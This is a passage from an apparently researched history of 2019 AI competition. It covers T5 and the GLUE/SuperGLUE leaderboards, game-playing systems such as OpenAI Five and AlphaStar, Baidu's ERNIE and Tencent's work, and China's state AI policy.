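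At Google, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) compared many published training methods one at a time, then combined the best choices in a much larger model called T5. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, was similar to Facebook's earlier work on RoBERTa but more thorough.

T5 handles every task as text in and text out. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it produces "Das ist gut." Asked to rate how similar two sentences are, it writes out a number such as "2.6". BERT could not do this, because it produces one prediction for each token of its input and cannot easily write a passage. For training text, the team used simple rules to clean up a month of scraped web pages, which left about 750 GB. They threw out any page containing a curly bracket, for example, because curly brackets are common in computer code and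 rare in ordinary writing.

The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as RoBERTa. Raffel and colleagues trained five sizes, and their average scores on GLUE, the main set of English language tests, rose from 77.4 with 60 million parameters to 90.3 with 11 billion. Training a 220-million-parameter model on about 30 times as much text raised its score by 1.5 points, and better methods added another 1.2. But the team considered the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important ingredient in its best results. T5 set records on 18 of 24 tasks but on none of the translation tests, where other labs used more specialised methods.

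### How GLUE worked

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tests of English. A lab ran its model on the test questions and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored them and published a ranking. The correct answers to several of the tests were private, which made cheating harder. The overall score was the unweighted average of the nine test scores.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people did. They hired online workers, gave them 20 practice examples for each test, and took the majority answer of five workers on each of up to 500 questions. Where a test has two measures, the table shows their average.

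| Test | What the model must decide | Test questions | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 1,000 | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 1,800 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 1,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 1,400 | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| QQP | Are two questions the same? | 391,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
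| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 20,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 5,400 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? (little training data) | 3,000 | 93.6 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | Whom or what does a pronoun refer to? | 146 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| Average | | | 87.1 | 80.5 |

The human average of 87.1 understates how well people can do. On QQP, the workers had to guess what the makers of the test counted as "the same" question, while BERT had 364,000 examples to learn from. When Nangia and Bowman kept only questions on which all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5. BERT's average also fell to 68.5 when it was fine-tuned on at most 500 examples per test.

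### How the lead changed hands

The next table shows the top of the leaderboard on the dates when papers recorded it. ALBERT, a Google model from *ALBERT* (2019), reused the same parameters across its layers.

| Date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | best model at launch | GLUE's creators | 70.0 |
| Mid-2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 80.5 |
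| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN, early version | Microsoft | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN | Microsoft | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon and Google | 88.4 |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 88.5 |
| By 24 October 2019 | ALBERT | Google | 89.4 |
| October 2019 paper, later revised | T5 | Google | 90.3 |

Google probably submitted T5's score of 90.3 after the paper first came out, because no model had passed 90 until one from Baidu did in December 2019.

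The lead changed hands three times in less than five months after Microsoft passed the human baseline. Some of these changes meant very little. All nine tests count equally, so each of WNLI's 146 questions was worth about 0.08 points of the overall average, and Facebook's 0.1-point lead over XLNet in July was only slightly more than that.

Microsoft's own milestone depended on the same small test, WNLI. Until then, no system had scored above 65.1 on it, which a model could get by always giving the more common answer. Microsoft attributed its improvement mainly to a new way of handling the test, which compared the pronoun with each noun it might refer to and raised the WNLI score to 89.0. That increase alone added 2.7 points to MT-DNN's average, which would otherwise have been about 84.9, well short of the human baseline.

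Labs also raised their scores in ways that had little to do with better language models. On QNLI, they began to rank all the candidate sentences for a question against each other, which is easier than judging each one separately. Facebook adopted this method to keep its leaderboard entry competitive, but judged each sentence separately when it compared RoBERTa with BERT. Facebook also combined the answers of five to seven copies of RoBERTa on each test, and ALBERT's developers combined six to 17. T5 got its score without combining as many copies, which makes its lead of 0.9 over ALBERT more impressive.

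### SuperGLUE

Once several models had passed the human score on GLUE, it was little use for comparing them. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built a replacement, *SuperGLUE*. They asked other researchers for ideas, received about 30, and rejected those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without special training. The eight tests they chose included harder versions of some of GLUE's problems and new kinds of question. In one test, the model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass.

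People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE, a benchmark released in 2019. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, and its creators expected the gap to be hard to close. Later that year, RoBERTa reached 84.6 and T5 reached 88.9, closing 95% of the gap between the better BERT result and people.

This did not mean that T5 understood English nearly as well as people do. On two reading tests it scored far above the human baseline, which made Raffel and colleagues suspect that the scoring favoured machines. But on the tests about causes and pronouns, people got every question right and T5 missed 5–6% of each. According to CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, an unsigned history of the two benchmarks, SuperGLUE scores levelled off at around 91 in 2022 and developers then largely stopped submitting models.

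### Dota 2, StarCraft II and poker

The games had no common leaderboard. Each lab chose its own game and arranged its own match, so their results are harder to compare.

OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A player sees only the parts of the map near friendly units, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training, in which five copies of one network each controlled a hero. They played 80% of their practice games against the current version of themselves and 20% against older versions, so that they could still beat earlier strategies. The program earned rewards for winning and for smaller successes such as collecting gold,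 because a single reward after 20,000 decisions would give little guidance about which ones were good.

Training took ten months, during which the game's makers kept changing its rules. Starting again after each change was impractical, so OpenAI's engineers transferred what the network had learned into a modified network that initially behaved the same way, then continued training. They did this more than 20 times, and switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the decisive match.

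On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out some items. OpenAI's programmers had written fixed rules for certain choices, such as which items to buy. The program also received data directly from the game, while a human player has to click around the screen to find the same information. These conditions limit what the victory shows, but no program had beaten the world champions before, even at a reduced version of the game.

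A two-game match might also have been too short to reveal the program's weaknesses, so OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, though 29 teams beat it at least once. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, usually because they were losing. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating records of human games. It then trained in a league of programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. A program that plays only against its latest version can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, forgetting how to beat one as it learns to beat another. In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, but it lost a live game when it had to move its view around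 the map as a person does. By October it played under stricter limits on its view and speed, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. AlphaStar was still not the best player in the world, but it played the full game of StarCraft II, while OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2.

In July 2019, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon presented Pluribus, a program that played six-player poker. It learned by playing against copies of itself. After each hand, it worked out how much better other choices would have done and made the better ones more likely next time. During real games it also looked a few moves ahead, allowing for opponents to change how they played. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, it won about five times the minimum opening bet per 100 hands. The standard error was about half that size, so luck was an unlikely explanation, but the exact margin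 was uncertain. Training took only eight days on one 64-core server with no GPUs, which showed that the right method for a problem could still make a huge training run unnecessary.

DeepMind's MuZero was the most general of the game programs. Earlier systems that planned ahead at chess or Go needed the rules in advance to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, predicts how a move would change that list, and estimates how promising the result is. It then searches through many of these predicted moves. MuZero still reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it set new records on a collection of Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had done poorly. But it learned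 each game separately and still needed a huge number of practice games.

### Why the labs could copy each other

Each lab published enough for its rivals to build on. BERT used the Transformer and matched the size of OpenAI's GPT. Microsoft's MT-DNN was a fine-tuned version of BERT. Facebook's RoBERTa used BERT's method and GPT-2's way of splitting text into tokens, and XLNet later used RoBERTa's training settings. T5 used an idea from MT-DNN about mixing several tasks during training.

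Withholding work did not always stop competitors from building on it. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training text, but it described how it chose the pages. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who did not work for OpenAI, made their own version and released it for free. By July, Facebook was using their version to train RoBERTa.

People also moved between organisations. Omer Levy helped create GLUE in 2018 while at the University of Washington. A year later he was at Facebook and co-authored both SuperGLUE and RoBERTa. Amanpreet Singh moved from New York University to Facebook between GLUE and SuperGLUE. Felix Hill of DeepMind worked on both benchmarks. Zihang Dai, one of XLNet's two lead authors, belonged to Carnegie Mellon and Google at the same time.

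But fine-tuning a rival's model was much easier than training one from scratch. Microsoft took the lead on GLUE with a model based on BERT only six days before Scott's email about how far Microsoft was behind Google. Its place on the leaderboard was therefore weak evidence that it could produce the next BERT itself.

### Which line of work mattered more?

Scott had come to care more about language because he could see it improving Google's products, and by June 2019 he had good evidence of its commercial value. It was less clear which kind of language model would matter most. BERT and its successors led the benchmarks and were the models Google and Facebook used. GPT-2 could write, but it was mediocre at most of the tasks the benchmarks measured.

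OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. OpenAI tested it on SuperGLUE by putting up to 32 worked examples before each question, without changing any of the model's parameters. Although OpenAI had spent a great deal on GPT-3, it averaged 71.8, about the same as the better BERT baseline and 17 points below T5.

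The leaderboard compared models after fine-tuning, though, and T5 needed hundreds or thousands of labelled examples for most tests. GPT-3 needed only a few dozen, and the same model could translate, answer questions or write an article without retraining. Nangia and Bowman had identified learning from few examples as a serious weakness of BERT, and it was GPT-3's greatest strength. GPT-3's results also supported OpenAI's prediction that GPT-2's abilities would grow with more computing and data. Accuracy on the last-word test without examples rose from 63% for GPT-2 to 76% for GPT-3.

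After GPT-3, the case for spending much more on language models was far stronger than it had been in 2019. But GPT-3 did not show that predicting the next word was a better training method than filling in gaps, because nobody had trained a BERT of the same size for comparison.

The work on games was useful later mainly because its methods also worked on other problems. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which makes successful actions more likely but limits how much the program can change at each step. In 2022 OpenAI used the same algorithm to train ChatGPT, with rewards based on which answers people preferred.

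## How close were Baidu and Tencent to the frontier?

In December 2019 Baidu's language model ERNIE took first place on GLUE, the main set of English language tests, with a score of 90.1. It was the first model to pass 90, and people averaged 87.1. Microsoft and Google came second and third. This was the strongest evidence in 2019 that a Chinese company had caught up with the leading American labs, though it was better evidence of the quality of Baidu's methods than of how large a model it could train.

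### Hiding whole names

Baidu built ERNIE on Google's BERT, which learns by predicting randomly hidden tokens. In Chinese, each token is usually a single character, and most characters have no clear meaning until they are combined with others. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language* gives the example of 灵 (líng), which appears in the words for "clever" and "soul". "Boston" is written with three characters, 波士顿, and a model given two of them can predict the third without having learned anything about the city.

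Baidu's researchers therefore hid whole phrases and names. In *ERNIE*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained the model in three stages, hiding single characters, then phrases, then the names of people, places, organisations and products. The same method works in English. Baidu's own example was "Harry Potter is a series of fantasy novels written by J. K. Rowling":

| Model | What it might see |
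|---|---|
| BERT | ___ Potter is a series ___ fantasy novels ___ by J. ___ Rowling |
| ERNIE | Harry Potter is ___ ___ ___ fantasy novels written by ___ ___ ___ |

BERT can predict a missing "K." from the "J." and "Rowling" on either side. When the whole name is missing, the surrounding words help little, and the model does better if it has learned who wrote the Harry Potter books.

Sun and colleagues removed a name or term from each of six Chinese passages and asked Baidu's ERNIE and Google's BERT to restore it. ERNIE got five right, and its one mistake was to give Melbourne as the capital of Australia. BERT got none right, and three of its answers were not Chinese words. The comparison is weak evidence because it used only six passages, all hand-picked.

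A better test was whether the model could tell if one sentence followed from another. With a tenth of the training text, the model scored 76.8% when it learned from single characters, 77.3% with phrases added and 77.6% with names as well. Using all the text raised the score to 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for BERT. The new way of hiding words and the extra text each added 0.8 points. Nearly 90% of the training sentences came from Baidu's own encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum.

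Baidu may have got the idea of hiding whole phrases from the Chinese language, but other labs had it too. *Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (2020) compares ERNIE's phrase method to hiding runs of consecutive words, which it credits to BERT's creators.

### Seven training tasks

Baidu published a new version in July 2019. *ERNIE 2.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes seven training tasks, all of which get their answers from existing text or records:

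- fill in hidden phrases and names
- predict whether a word has a capital letter
- predict whether a word appears elsewhere in the document
- put the shuffled pieces of a paragraph back in order
- judge whether two sentences are neighbours, come from different parts of one document, or come from different documents
- identify the logical relation between two sentences
- judge whether a web page's title matches a search query

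Baidu used records from a search engine for the last task. It treated a title that users clicked as a strong match to the query, one that they saw and ignored as a weak match, and a random title as no match. Google had similar records, but a lab without a search engine would have struggled to get them. Baidu had 4.5 billion tokens of this data in Chinese and used none in English, so the data cannot have directly improved the model's English scores.

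A model that learns tasks one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Baidu avoided this by continuing to train on the old tasks as it added new ones. In a small experiment with four tasks and the same number of training steps for each, the model scored 77.3 on a sentence test when it learned the tasks in turn, 78.7 when it learned them all together, and 79.0 with Baidu's method. Most of the gain came from keeping the old tasks in training, which ordinary joint training also does.

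Baidu's ERNIE 2.0 scored 83.6 on GLUE, against 80.5 for a BERT of the same size. It also beat XLNet on seven of the eight tests on which Baidu's researchers compared the two. But RoBERTa, which Facebook published in the same month, beat ERNIE 2.0 on six of the seven tests where the published figures are directly comparable.

### Was 90.1 a real lead?

The table shows the top of the GLUE leaderboard in December 2019. The scores below ERNIE's come from *SMART* (2019), which recorded them on 5 December.

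| Model | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Baidu | unknown | 90.1 |
| MT-DNN-SMART | Microsoft | 356 million | 89.9 |
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | 89.7 |
| ALBERT | Google | 235 million | 89.4 |
| People | | | 87.1 |

Baidu led Microsoft by 0.2 points, equivalent to fewer than three of the 146 questions in GLUE's pronoun test. Google later raised T5's score to 90.3, above ERNIE's.

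Tuning for the leaderboard could easily produce a larger difference than Baidu's lead. According to *SMART*, one copy of RoBERTa with Microsoft's new fine-tuning method scored 88.4. The full entry, which added training on several tasks, extra data and, on some tests, combined copies of the model, scored 89.9. That 1.5-point gain was more than seven times Baidu's lead. Raffel and colleagues, who built T5, noted that most of the top entries relied heavily on combining models. Baidu did not say in its announcement whether its ERNIE entry did this.

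ERNIE gained 6.5 points between July and December. In Synced's *Baidu’s Pre-training Model ERNIE Achieves New NLP Benchmark Record*, Baidu listed several improvements. ERNIE now chose which words to hide during training partly by measuring how much more often they occurred together than chance would predict, so it relied less on separate phrase-finding tools. Baidu also added conversations to the training data and a new task about different expressions for the same person or thing.

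But nearly half of the gain came from the pronoun test. ERNIE 2.0 scored 67.8 on it in July, and Baidu said the December version equalled or beat the best result, which was 94.5 on 5 December. The test counts for a ninth of the total, so that rise was worth at least 3.0 points. Baidu's new task may have helped, but Microsoft had shown in June that handling the test differently could produce a similar jump.

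GLUE scores also had little room left to rise, as Nangia and Bowman had pointed out in May. Baidu did not take first place on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder replacement, until July 2021, when *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) reported a score of 90.6, again 0.2 points ahead of the next entry.

### ERNIE's size

The larger version of ERNIE 2.0 had the same network dimensions as the larger version of BERT, which has about 340 million parameters. GPT-2 had more than four times as many, and T5 32 times. Baidu's December model might have been bigger, since Baidu said it had "optimized the model structure" but didn't give a size.

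Baidu trained the larger ERNIE 2.0 on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs but did not publish the total number of steps. In its small experiment, each task received 50,000 steps. If all seven tasks received as many in the full run, which used batches of 393,216 tokens, training would have taken roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is around a seventh of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2 and less than a hundredth of its figure for T5.

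The true number of steps could have been much higher. But even if Baidu had run all 64 GPUs for a month at 30% of their peak speed, training would have used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than GPT-2's training compute, but less than Epoch AI's figure for RoBERTa and about a fifth of its figure for T5.

Baidu deserves credit for reaching the top of GLUE with a small model, and Microsoft's entry was small too. But neither result shows that the company behind it could have trained a model as large as T5. At that size, engineers have to make far more chips work together, and a failed run costs more.

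### Were Baidu's models better in Chinese?

Baidu served mainly Chinese speakers, so a comparison in Chinese would have been fairer, but no broad Chinese benchmark existed until 2020, and companies chose their own tests. In April 2019 Baidu reported that the first ERNIE beat BERT by 0.4 to 1.9 points on all five Chinese tasks it had tried. The July paper added four more tasks, and the first ERNIE scored below BERT on the three that tested reading. Baidu said this was because it had trained the model only on short passages.

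The version of Baidu's ERNIE 2.0 that was the same size as Google's Chinese BERT beat it on all nine tasks tested, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But Baidu had about 15 billion tokens of Chinese training data, while Google had used roughly 0.4 billion, from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison therefore shows that Baidu had a better Chinese model, but not how much of the advantage came from its methods rather than its extra data.

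Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced *CLUE*, which they believed to be the first comprehensive Chinese-language benchmark. Its nine tasks include choosing the right idiom to fill a gap in a passage. The tests use original Chinese text, not translations from English.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 69.2 |
| First ERNIE, smaller version | 69.7 |
| BERT, smaller version, with whole words hidden and more text | 70.3 |
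| RoBERTa, larger version, with whole words hidden | 74.9 |
| People | 85.1 |

The first ERNIE beat BERT by only half a point. Xu and colleagues did not test ERNIE 2.0, so their results understate what Baidu could do by the end of 2019. They found that hiding whole words improved results, which supports ERNIE's basic idea. Larger models and more text also improved results.

People still scored ten points higher than the best model on CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, although the leading models had already passed the human baseline on GLUE, its English counterpart. Chinese researchers also had much less public text to work with, and Xu and colleagues had to collect and clean 214 GB themselves. Baidu's private data gave it a real advantage over these researchers, but a much smaller one over Google, which could also access the Chinese web.

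### Tencent's game player

Tencent's best-known AI result of the year came from its own game, Honor of Kings, which belongs to the same genre as Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu et al., 2019) describes a program trained to play the game's one-on-one mode.

The program learned by playing against itself. Each game ran on a CPU core, and Tencent used GPUs to adjust the network based on the results. With 18,000 cores and 48 GPUs for each hero, Tencent generated about 500 years of play a day. After about six hours of training with one hero, the program began to beat the game's built-in computer player every time. It reached the level of the top 1% of human players after 30 hours and of professionals after 70.

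| | Tencent's program | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Honor of Kings, one against one | Dota 2, five against five |
| Heroes | 8, each trained separately | 17, all played by one network |
| GPUs adjusting the network | 48 per hero | about 500 to 1,536 |
| Training time | about 80 hours for one hero | 180 days, over ten months |
| Results against professionals | won 15 of 16 games | beat the world champions 2–0 |
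| Results against the public | won 2,096 of 2,100 (99.8%) | won 7,215 of 7,257 (99.4%) |

The win rates are similar, but OpenAI's task was much harder. Its program had to coordinate five heroes in games that lasted about 45 minutes, while Tencent's controlled one hero in games that lasted about seven minutes. Both players in Tencent's matches also used the same hero, so the program did not have to learn how different heroes match up. OpenAI had already shown a program that played one-on-one Dota 2 in 2017.

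If each of the eight heroes took about 80 hours to train, Tencent used roughly 31,000 GPU-hours to adjust its networks. OpenAI used at least 2.2 million, about 70 times as many, though its total includes a lot of work it would not have repeated. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch using about a fifth as much computation as the original, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the old one.

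Ye and colleagues borrowed from OpenAI. They based their rewards on OpenAI Five's and used a similar way of representing actions, along with OpenAI's training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. But they also found a weakness in that algorithm. It compares how likely an action is under the new version of the program and under the version that played the game:

r = new probability ÷ old probability

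The algorithm multiplies two numbers, r and A. The first, r, is the new version's probability of choosing an action divided by the old version's. A is positive if the action turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. When r is large, the algorithm limits the result only if A is positive. If a bad action has A = −1 and the new version is ten times as likely to choose it, the result is −10, and this one example can change the network drastically. Tencent set a floor of 3 × A, which is −3 in this case.

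Large ratios were likely in Tencent's system because many machines were playing with slightly outdated versions of the program. OpenAI had the same problem. Berner and colleagues found that data only a few minutes old slowed training significantly, so OpenAI's machines sent in results every 30 seconds of play. Tencent's solution was a useful technical contribution, but not a new approach to game playing.

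Tencent had 1,064 GPUs for the project, about two thirds of OpenAI's peak number, but divided them among parallel experiments. It also had 600,000 processor cores. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Tencent's next system could play the full game with a large pool of heroes and beat top esports players. Tencent was therefore perhaps a year and a half behind OpenAI in this genre, and was still working on it after OpenAI had stopped.

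### Training an image model in 6.6 minutes

In July 2018 Tencent set a speed record for training ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a training time of 6.6 minutes on 2,048 Nvidia P40 GPUs. The previous best on GPUs was 15 minutes with 1,024, and Tencent's version was also slightly more accurate.

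Combining the results from so many chips was the hard part. In a common method, the chips form a ring and pass pieces of their results around it. Jia and colleagues credit Baidu with introducing this method to deep learning and call it a very important contribution. A ring of p chips takes 2(p − 1) steps, or 2,046 for 1,024 chips. With that many chips, the messages also become too small to use the network efficiently.

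Tencent divided the chips into groups of k. Each group combined its results on one chip, those chips exchanged results in a smaller ring, and each then sent the answer back to its group:

steps = 4(k − 1) + 2(p/k − 1)

With groups of 16, this takes 60 + 126 = 186 steps. Tencent used this method for small messages and the ordinary ring for large ones. It also stored many numbers at half the usual precision and set a separate learning rate for each layer so that the network could learn from batches of about 64,000 images without losing accuracy.

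The record was later beaten. *HPC AI500* (2020) lists a time of 224 seconds and one from 2019 of 74.7 seconds. The record was also for speed rather than size, as the whole run used about 225 GPU-hours, while RoBERTa took more than 120,000.

But it shows that Tencent could train one model on 2,048 GPUs a year before Facebook trained RoBERTa on half as many. Tencent's P40s had only about a tenth of the peak speed of Facebook's V100s, but at 30% of their own peak speed, they could have done the arithmetic for RoBERTa in one to two weeks. Tencent therefore had enough hardware to try training a language model, though doing so would have brought its own engineering problems.

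### Chips and software

Both companies depended on Nvidia chips. Baidu trained ERNIE 2.0 on V100s, and Tencent used a mixture of P40s and V100s for its game-playing AI. Baidu had announced its own AI chip, Kunlun, in July 2018. In December 2019 Baidu and Samsung, the manufacturer, said that development was complete and that mass production would begin early the next year. They promoted the chip mainly for running trained models such as ERNIE, and it came too late for the training runs of 2019, when Google was already using its third-generation TPU.

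The main domestic alternative for training was the Ascend 910, which the telecommunications company Huawei launched in August 2019. Its advertised peak speed was 256 trillion operations per second, about twice that of Nvidia's V100. But researchers had written most of their code for Nvidia's chips and would have had to adapt it to switch. Both Chinese chips also depended on foreign factories, Samsung's in South Korea for Kunlun and TSMC's in Taiwan for the Ascend.

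Baidu was more independent in software. It trained ERNIE 2.0 with PaddlePaddle, its own free toolkit for building neural networks, and released the code and English models. But Xu and colleagues wrote their Chinese benchmark for Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, and Google gave them time on its TPUs. Tencent's game researchers built a tool for converting models from TensorFlow and Caffe, another American toolkit. PaddlePaddle gave Baidu an alternative if it lost access to foreign software, but it had not become the standard even in China.

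### Where the effort went

Baidu used ERNIE to help its search engine answer questions, to remove duplicate stories from its news feed and to improve its voice assistant, Xiao Du. Baidu said that the share of searches satisfied by the first result had risen by 16 percentage points, and attributed this to ERNIE, but it did not explain how it measured satisfaction.

Baidu had good reason to concentrate on search. It had 70% of the Chinese search market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu tops Microsoft and Google in teaching AI to understand human language*, but people could increasingly find news, videos and shops inside WeChat without using a search engine. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was building a rival search engine. Better search also protected Baidu's advertising, which brought in most of its revenue.

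Baidu's other large commitment was self-driving cars. In September 2019 it began trial rides with 45 robotaxis in Changsha. Tencent used AI to screen medical images for signs of disease, choose advertisements and recommend content. Games were one of its largest businesses, so a program that could play Honor of Kings well had practical uses, such as testing new heroes or giving players a stronger opponent.

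Like Baidu and Tencent, Google and Facebook put AI into their products. But Google also supported researchers who trained models far larger than any product yet needed, such as T5 in 2019. Neither Baidu nor Tencent published a project of that kind that year.

### Methods, scale and ambition

Baidu's methods were close to the frontier. Like Facebook, Microsoft and others, it improved on BERT within months, and other labs adopted its way of combining results across GPUs. MIT Technology Review treated ERNIE as evidence that AI research benefits from a variety of contributors, but warned that another team would probably soon overtake it. Tencent's engineering was also strong, but its game-playing system drew more on OpenAI's work than ERNIE 2.0 did on any one rival's.

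Baidu and Tencent were well behind in scale. Published runs suggest that Google's largest language model used at least five times as much computing as Baidu's ERNIE 2.0, and perhaps a hundred times as much. OpenAI's game-playing system used at least 70 times as many GPU-hours as Tencent's. Unpublished projects might narrow these gaps, but Baidu had good reason to advertise a larger model if it had one.

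People at the time disagreed about how much this mattered. Kai-Fu Lee expected data and competent engineering to decide the contest, and by that standard Baidu and Tencent were strong competitors. Raffel and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving as hardware became cheaper, but also wanted more research on getting good results from small ones. Berner and colleagues predicted that scale would matter even more as tasks grew harder.

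Ambition is harder to measure than chips or money, but it probably explains more of the gap in scale. Baidu could have afforded more than 64 GPUs for a language model, since it spent about $900 million on buildings and equipment in 2019. Tencent already had 2,048 GPUs working as one machine in 2018, and its best-known use of them was training an image model in less than seven minutes.

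## How did the Chinese state support its technology companies?

China's government helped Baidu and Tencent mainly by keeping foreign rivals out of the Chinese market and by giving the two companies' AI products access to roads, hospitals and public data. It spent far less on AI research than many Americans believed, and it expected the companies it favoured to pay for their own projects.

### The 2017 plan

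In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | lead the world in some technologies | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
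| 2030 | become the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

One trillion RMB was about $145 billion at the 2019 exchange rate. The financial targets are imprecise because "related industries" could include almost any business that uses software. The State Council also did not say how it would judge whether China had caught up.

It said that China led the world in recognising speech and images, but lacked major original results in basic theory and algorithms, depended on others for high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

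The Ministry of Science and Technology managed the plan through an office that worked with fifteen ministries and departments, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. In December 2017 the industry ministry added an action plan for 2018 to 2020 with some measurable goals. The State Council set no total budget and told officials to use existing funds and attract private money. It let companies such as Baidu and Tencent choose their own technical approach, including how large a language model or game-playing program to train.

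### Local officials and guidance funds

MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) describes the State Council's AI plan as more of a "wish list". It contrasts the plan with high-speed rail, where the central government designed a network and state-owned companies built it for about $360 billion. For AI, the State Council listed hundreds of things it wanted, including maritime robots and smart fisheries. Local officials who wanted promotion then looked for items they could deliver.

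Local government projects varied widely in size. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund and offered research subsidies of 5 million yuan to each company that moved there. Cities could also apply to become AI pilot zones. The science ministry planned about 20 by 2023 and had set up 11 by March 2020, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

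MacroPolo expected this approach to waste tens of billions of dollars but to spread existing technology fairly well. It was less sure that the approach would produce breakthroughs, because deep learning had come from a few researchers in a neglected part of the field, not from a government campaign.

Much of the local government money went through guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. A government body contributes some of the capital and seeks the rest from state-owned companies, banks and private investors. The fund buys stakes in businesses, directly or through other funds. To attract outside money, the government often gives up part of its returns and bears most of the losses.

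By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand government guidance funds, which together aimed to raise over $1.7 trillion. They had raised no more than a third of that, most planned to spend their money over as long as ten years, and many invested in local infrastructure, so the state's support was much smaller than the target suggested. Baidu and Tencent were rich listed companies, so this kind of investment probably mattered much more to smaller firms.

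### The national team

Baidu and Tencent benefited more directly from the "national team". In November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies to run "open innovation platforms", each in a different field, and in 2018 it added a fifth, the facial-recognition company SenseTime. The table shows what each received, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019).

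| Company | Field | Help from the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | self-driving cars | places to test its vehicles |
| Alibaba | city management | access to city infrastructure |
| Tencent | medical imaging | access to public medical data |
| iFlytek | speech | access to the courts |
| SenseTime | computer vision | access to surveillance systems |

At a hospital centre in Shenzhen, residents could have Tencent's system check them remotely for eye damage caused by diabetes. iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on software for handling cases.

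In August 2019 the ministry added ten companies to the national AI platform (Zhao, *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform*, 2019). Huawei covered basic hardware and software, and Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker, covered video sensing. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists the others: Yitu and Megvii for other kinds of computer vision, JD.com for supply chains, Ping An for finance, Xiaomi for smart homes, Qihoo 360 for cybersecurity, TAL for education and MiningLamp for marketing.

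Under the ministry's August 2019 rules, translated in CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work*, a company on the team had to share software tools and test data, help smaller businesses use them, commit its own money, staff and equipment, and submit a report each year. The ministry could close a platform if the company failed in its duties or if the platform had "a negative effect on society", a phrase officials could interpret broadly.

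DigiChina thought the companies would probably have built such platforms anyway, and MacroPolo judged that the title mostly recognised firms that were already leading. But a company cannot normally get hospital records or permission to test cars on public roads by spending more on research, so the access was valuable.

State support had little to do with the work on which Baidu and Tencent competed with American labs in 2019. Baidu was competing in language and Tencent in games, but the state had designated Baidu to work on autonomous driving and Tencent on medical imaging. None of the state's designated platforms was assigned to train very large general models.

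### How much did the government spend on research?

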